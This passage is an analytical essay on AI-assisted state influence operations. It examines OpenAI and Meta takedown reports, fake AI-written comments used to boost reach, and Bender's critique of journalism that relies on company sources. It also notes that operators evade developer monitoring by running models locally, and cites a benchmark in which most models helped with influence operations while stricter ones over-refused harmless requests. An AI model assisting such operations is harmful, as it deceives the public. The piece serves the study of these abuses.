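The strength of this evidence depends on the outlet. One of the fake authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site. Anyone can sign up to post there, and staff do not review posts before publication, so the posts do not show that AI prose convinced an editor. The London-based Middle East Monitor is stronger evidence. It published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to an NBC News count that Huo cites. It later took down their author pages and did not respond to Huo's request for comment.

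Nimmo's distinction between making content and distributing it is less clear when someone submits an article to an editor, because an editor who accepts the article also gives it readers. Better English can therefore win an audience if the editor judges partly by the writing. But nobody can say how many of the articles editors would have accepted without ChatGPT's help. A competent human translator might have done as well, at greater cost.

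According to OpenAI, of the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got their material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, but if OpenAI measured reach with the Breakout Scale, it is also partly true by definition. The scale usually ranks an operation with mainstream coverage above one that stays on social media, regardless of how many people saw each.

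### The Iranian meme accounts

Meta's Iranian case from August 2026 is different because the operators built their own following. They posed as American activists, students and graphic designers, and ran meme accounts that criticized Republicans and posted about immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. The Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers.

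Meta told Axios that the campaign's reach was "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited." That is still more than most state-backed campaigns achieve. The operators also tried to reach larger audiences by tagging politicians and journalists in their posts. They messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose collaborations, but none accepted.

There is little reason to credit AI with attracting the followers. According to Meta, only some of the content was AI-generated. The International Burke Institute used AI more thoroughly but attracted only about 400 followers on Facebook and Instagram combined. Memes that mocked one American party probably had a more natural audience than an index of national sovereignty. The operators behind the memes had also learned how to find that audience.

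Operations can also gain followers by advertising. Meta removed a network run from France and Spain, with links to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. Its Facebook pages had about 184,200 followers after it spent around $21,400 on advertisements. The operators first ran patriotic advertisements with no political content, which built a real audience and avoided Meta's rules on political advertising. They then began posting political material to those followers. If the advertisements brought in all the followers, each cost about 12 cents. The Burke Institute's operators spent about $16 per follower. Both networks used AI in some form, so the difference in cost more likely comes from how they sought readers.

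### Using AI to distribute

A network that Meta traced to Israel further challenges Nimmo's argument. Meta believes the network was a for-hire business with several clients. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists in countries including France, Britain and Togo. Alongside these, the operators ran clusters of automated accounts that used an AI service to write comments relevant to each post.

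The comments were meant to make the main accounts look popular. Social media platforms tend to promote posts that seem to be getting responses, so a post with a lively discussion can reach people who don't follow the account. The operators called the tactic "Mother-Child." Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts, with about 248,000 followers, and found only about $100 in advertising.

In this case AI helped with distribution. Fake engagement is much older than ChatGPT, but comments that respond to the post are harder to recognize as fake than the same phrase pasted repeatedly. Meta did not report how much the comments increased the audience, or how many of the followers were real people. The network had more than a thousand accounts, and some may well have followed one another.

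The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarizes a New York Times investigation into similar efforts by groups in China, Iran and Israel, which used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. The number of bots measures output. These groups would have solved the distribution problem only if the bots brought in human readers, as an influencer or an editor does.

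## Whether company reports are a sound basis for the story

Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, sharply criticized Bond's June 2025 article on OpenAI's takedowns, objecting that its only sources were an OpenAI employee, Ben Nimmo, and OpenAI's own threat reports. She made the criticism that summer in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a post in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter she writes with Alex Hanna and others. The National Education Policy Center later republished the post. Neither Bond nor NPR appears to have replied publicly.

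Bender is right about the sources. Bond quoted only Nimmo, and the story has no comment on the findings from outside researchers, Chinese officials, social media companies or the makers of the Taiwanese game that one operation attacked. Bond did make the story's dependence on OpenAI clear by attributing almost every finding to the company or Nimmo. One exception is the unsourced statement that China "is ramping up its efforts to influence opinion and conduct surveillance online." An independent expert could have tested that claim.

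### Bender's four charges

Bender first charges that the story helped OpenAI's lobbying. Readers who see China as the enemy and OpenAI as the defender may accept the company's argument that regulation would let China win. OpenAI did make that argument in March 2025, when it sent the White House proposals to neutralize any benefit China might get from "overly burdensome state laws" on American AI companies (OpenAI, 2025). It also argued that the United States could lose its lead to China if American models could not learn from copyrighted material. Fortune (2025) described the proposals as a request for protection from state AI bills, with frequent references to China. OpenAI cited the proposals at the start of the threat report that Bond covered, but Bond did not mention them.

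A motive to publish findings doesn't make them false. Bond also named Russia, Iran, the Philippines, Cambodia and North Korea, and wrote about particular operators rather than Chinese people in general, so "Sinophobic" seems too strong. But Bond was sometimes more definite than OpenAI. Bond reported the company's statement that four cases "likely" came from China, but elsewhere wrote of "Chinese propagandists" without that qualifier. One user had claimed in a prompt to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify the claim.

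The conflict of interest was greater in June 2026, when OpenAI reported on campaigns against data centers and against OpenAI. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling. Still, OpenAI said the campaigns had not spread widely, which it would have had reason to omit if it were trying to exaggerate the threat.

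Bender also said the story shifted blame from OpenAI to its users. OpenAI made the tool, pushed competitors to release similar ones and, according to Bender, refused to watermark its text, which would have made it easier to identify later. Bond named ChatGPT in the first sentence, so readers knew whose product it was, but did not ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the abuse. OpenAI's report gave reasons to ask, because the Iranian operation was Storm-2035, which OpenAI had already banned the previous August, and the Philippine marketing company had tried several times to return after its ban.

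The question applies to other developers too. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers and found that most would help with a state influence operation at least some of the time. This supports Bender's view that the makers bear some responsibility. However, the models that resisted more also tended to refuse more harmless requests, so stricter limits may make a chatbot less useful to everyone else.

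The third charge, that the story played down other harms, is weaker. Bender mentioned fraud and reports of ChatGPT worsening mental health crises, but a news story about one threat report can't cover every harm a chatbot may cause. Bender has a better case on how Bond divided the space, because Bond gave the Cambodian scam only a few words, though OpenAI had found signs that its victims lost money. The scammers offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, then asked recruits for deposits, and some recruits later demanded refunds.

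Bond likewise called the Philippine case a "spam operation." OpenAI classed it as a covert influence operation that praised President Marcos and criticized the vice president. Its five TikTok channels had 6,000 to 12,000 followers each, and at least one video had more than a million views, though OpenAI warned that fake activity made these figures unreliable.

Finally, Bender charges that the story made surveillance by a private company seem normal. OpenAI can examine conversations without a warrant, and users may not realize that they are creating lasting records. Bond described a performance review and translated messages that OpenAI had found in users' chats, but did not ask how the company chose which accounts to investigate or how many innocent people's conversations its staff read. Those details aren't in OpenAI's report either. Bond's omission stands out because the story also described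 a surveillance tool that a China-linked group claimed could monitor protests in the West.

Bender did not mention a more concrete fault in Bond's reporting, which left out how small one China-linked group's activity was. In marketing materials, the group boasted of fake social media campaigns and efforts to recruit intelligence sources. Bond wrote that, according to OpenAI, these claims lined up with the group's online activity. OpenAI had added that the activity was on a "strikingly small scale," with nine X accounts and one website domain. Bond did report that OpenAI could not confirm whether the group had sent its letter to a US senator. But without the detail about scale, the group's boasts seem more credible than they did in OpenAI's report.

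### What only the developer can see

The best defense of using company reports is that nobody else has the same evidence. In *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, a Tech Policy Press analysis of Meta's reports, Goldstein (2024) argues that companies can make some of the strongest attributions because they hold data that independent researchers can't collect. Their reports also give those researchers new leads.

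A TikTok video from the Chinese operation Sneer Review shows how valuable OpenAI's access to its users' activity can be. The video falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. It had 199 comments, and a careful observer might have suspected that some were fake, but only OpenAI could see that the operators had generated 220 comments for it. This suggests that most of the apparent discussion was their own work.

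Outsiders can check other parts of the same report. OpenAI named a Telegram channel on which Russian operators posted in German and a website that regularly copied the posts word for word. French government investigators had already identified the website as part of a covert Russian network. In another case, Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Chinese group posing as American veterans. Meta had reported in 2022 that the group usually posted during Chinese working hours. OpenAI found that the group was now asking ChatGPT for the best times to reach its audience.

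Agreement between the two companies is useful, but their findings are not fully independent. Meta supplied the lead, Nimmo used to run threat intelligence there, and OpenAI rates operations on a scale he devised. Readers can use public posts to confirm that a campaign existed and see how people responded to it, but they have to trust OpenAI that ChatGPT wrote the posts and that the performance review existed.

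### Bond's sources in other articles

The June 2025 article is not typical of Bond's longer stories. Bond's June 2024 article on Russian propaganda combined reports by OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft with work by several outside groups. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, had found Doppelganger advertisements on Facebook aimed at French and German readers. Researchers from three other institutions had found articles by Russia's RT on hundreds of other websites. Bond also drew on US intelligence and the Treasury.

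These sources confirmed what the companies had found and also gave warnings of their own. Andy Carvin of the Digital Forensic Research Lab told Bond that people could end up blaming Russia for everything that happens online, since Russian operators exploit almost any local argument. Many researchers told her much the same. A similar comment about China in the 2025 article would have answered part of Bender's complaint about the article's framing.

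Bond's October 2026 article on the midterms uses no AI company reports. Darren Linvill of Clemson University and the research companies Graphika and Alethea supplied most of the evidence. Bond could therefore describe how a fake video spread from one account to another, which OpenAI usually can't see. But Graphika could say only that the operators had "likely" used AI, and nobody identified the tool or produced a prompt. The 2025 article, by contrast, has stronger evidence of how content was made than of how it spread.

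Outside sources can have interests too. Alethea is a threat intelligence company, and such companies can sell more when clients are worried about threats. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the two Democrats who spoke about Russia's aims, relied on a classified report that readers could not examine. Even so, Bond's readers could compare several accounts from sources with different interests, which they couldn't do in June 2025.

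### Sharing data with outsiders

Shortly after OpenAI's first report in 2024, Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta wrote *Propagandists are using AI too* for MIT Technology Review. They praised OpenAI for assessing the operations' impact instead of exaggerating the danger, but argued that outsiders can learn only so much from a company's description of an operation and that researchers need data to confirm or refute its claims.

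Social media companies had already shown that this was possible. They began publishing regular reports under public and regulatory pressure after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, as François and Douek (2021) recount in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, the company regularly released collections of posts from fake accounts linked to governments. Meta used to tell Graphika, the Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Stanford Internet Observatory about networks before removing them. This let researchers watch the accounts while they were active, which is much harder after a takedown.

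The three companies now share different things:

- Meta publishes follower counts and advertising figures for networks it removes, and created an archive of their content for researchers. In December 2024, Goldstein thought its advance sharing had slowed, because outside groups were publishing fewer takedown reports. In May 2026, Meta's public list of threat disruptions still ended with a report from December 2024. That alone does not show that Meta had stopped reporting, and it published another threat report in August 2026.
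- OpenAI publishes screenshots, descriptions of prompts and some names of accounts and websites. In a 2026 case study, OpenAI showed that an account in one Chinese campaign had posted the same images as an earlier operation, but said this did not prove a connection. Its June 2025 report includes no full set of prompts or accounts, so outsiders can check the chosen examples but not whether they are typical.
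- X shows how many views a post has and flags some users who may be hiding their location. Both helped researchers trace the October 2026 video. The regular data releases ended after Musk's takeover.

*The Accountability Paradox* (2025) argues that platforms' limits on automated data collection prevent independent testing and concentrate power in the platforms and their commercial partners. Goldstein notes that the law generally doesn't require platforms to remove political influence operations, so the platforms can largely decide how much to investigate and publish.

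Publishing a list of an operation's public posts raises few privacy concerns, but if AI developers released prompts, even more people could read private conversations, which is close to what Bender feared. One of Goldstein's proposals for Meta may suit OpenAI better. Outside researchers would join the company for a limited project, then publish their findings openly. They could check whether the prompts supported an attribution without OpenAI having to release them.

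### What the reports can't measure

Better data on known operations wouldn't reveal the ones nobody has caught. In February 2026, OpenAI warned that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Its June 2025 report described Chinese hacking groups that used ChatGPT while setting up DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on their own systems. A developer can't read the prompts or ban the user once a model runs on somebody else's computer.

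*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examines this possibility with models small enough for individuals to run. TechLetters argues in *AI propaganda factories*, a commentary on the research, that serious operators will therefore rarely appear in companies' periodic reports. If so, Nimmo's cases may overrepresent careless operators, and the small audiences in those cases are weaker evidence of how many people other operators reach. Early bans also make an operation's potential reach hard to judge. OpenAI caught Sneer Review "in its infancy," so nobody knows what audience it might have built.

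However, Goldstein points out that secrecy and popularity often conflict. The operators of one Indian network on Facebook made their posts visible only to friends, which probably helped them avoid detection but also kept the posts from spreading. A private AI model avoids some of this conflict because it hides the prompts while leaving the posts public. Researchers could still find those posts, and the 2025 study suggests a way to recognize them. Its AI-written characters kept such a consistent style that the consistency could reveal them.

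The figures for known operations can also be misleading. Operators exaggerate their results to superiors, and audience counts may include people who never chose to follow them. One China-linked account posing as a news outlet had 17,000 followers. Someone had created it under another name in 2014, used it for three days and then left it silent until 2024, so OpenAI suspected the operators had taken over an old account. Sneer Review's two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, but OpenAI made the operation's Category Three rating conditional on the engagement being real.

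Even 857,000 genuine views of a video don't show that anyone changed their mind. In Bond's December 2024 review of election deepfakes, Zeve Sanderson cautioned that researchers had no rigorous picture of AI use at scale. Takedown reports can't provide that picture by themselves because they describe the cases a company found, not a representative sample.

In the same article, Hany Farid distinguished between changing an election's outcome, which he doubted AI fakes had done, and affecting people's thinking. He described a general pollution of the information around voters, in which people "just started to give up." An operation could contribute to this without changing any race's result, and a company's count of likes and comments wouldn't show whether people had stopped trusting the news. Farid gave no measurement of the effect. Measuring it would require comparing people who saw the material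 with similar people who didn't, and OpenAI's June 2025 report contains no such comparison.
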